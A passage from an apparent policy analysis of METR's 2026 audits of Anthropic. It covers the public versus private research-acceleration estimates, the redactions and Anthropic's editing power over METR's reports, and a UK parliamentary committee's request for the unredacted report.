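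Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the two versions of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

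Anthropic's public statement was not false, and the company thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version would not have known how close the figure was or how unsure Anthropic was. METR could point this out only because it had seen the private report.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it wrote that it did not think the company's February report "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. This is some evidence that METR is willing to risk the relationship and that Anthropic did not punish it for the criticism.

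### What Anthropic removed

METR's control over its own text varied between publications. In September, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of a model called Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final wording. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. The table compares these with the November assessment.

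| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the text | What changed or disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access for tests | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version | METR does not list the edits |
| Misalignment risks, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
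| Research acceleration, 5 November | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have stopped publication of the October review, but readers got everything METR wanted to publish. In November METR had a stronger position, but far more was withheld from readers because METR had seen much more of what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A buyer should therefore ask what an auditee actually removed, as well as what the contract allowed it to remove.

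METR handled the November redactions about as openly as it could, disclosing them at the top of the report and including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to train models could worsen the risk METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction.

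The missing evidence affects some conclusions more than others. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers have to take this conclusion almost entirely on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Even if METR is honest, other experts might interpret the same data differently.

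This assessment therefore scores well on independence and poorly on what outsiders can verify. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's access looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, although METR studied one question rather than the whole company. But the scale measures how much the auditor can establish. A reader who sees only the redacted report must trust METR's judgement to be as confident as METR is, and that trust is a weaker basis than evidence. Cotra's colleagues had to ask readers for it two months after she warned, in September, against relying on "opaque judgment" about AI risk.

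### Anthropic's answer to Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted report. Pip White, who runs the company's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

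Anthropic's agreement is only weak confirmation of METR's estimate, because a company that sells AI may not mind customers and investors hearing that its models are improving twice as fast as before. A company's agreement tends to be stronger evidence when the auditor's finding is bad news for it, since companies usually resist such findings.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish commercial secrets, but argued that it could still show them privately to a parliamentary committee. If Anthropic agrees, the committee could check whether METR described the redactions fairly and whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. The committee would need advisers who understand how developers train frontier models and do not work for Anthropic's rivals.
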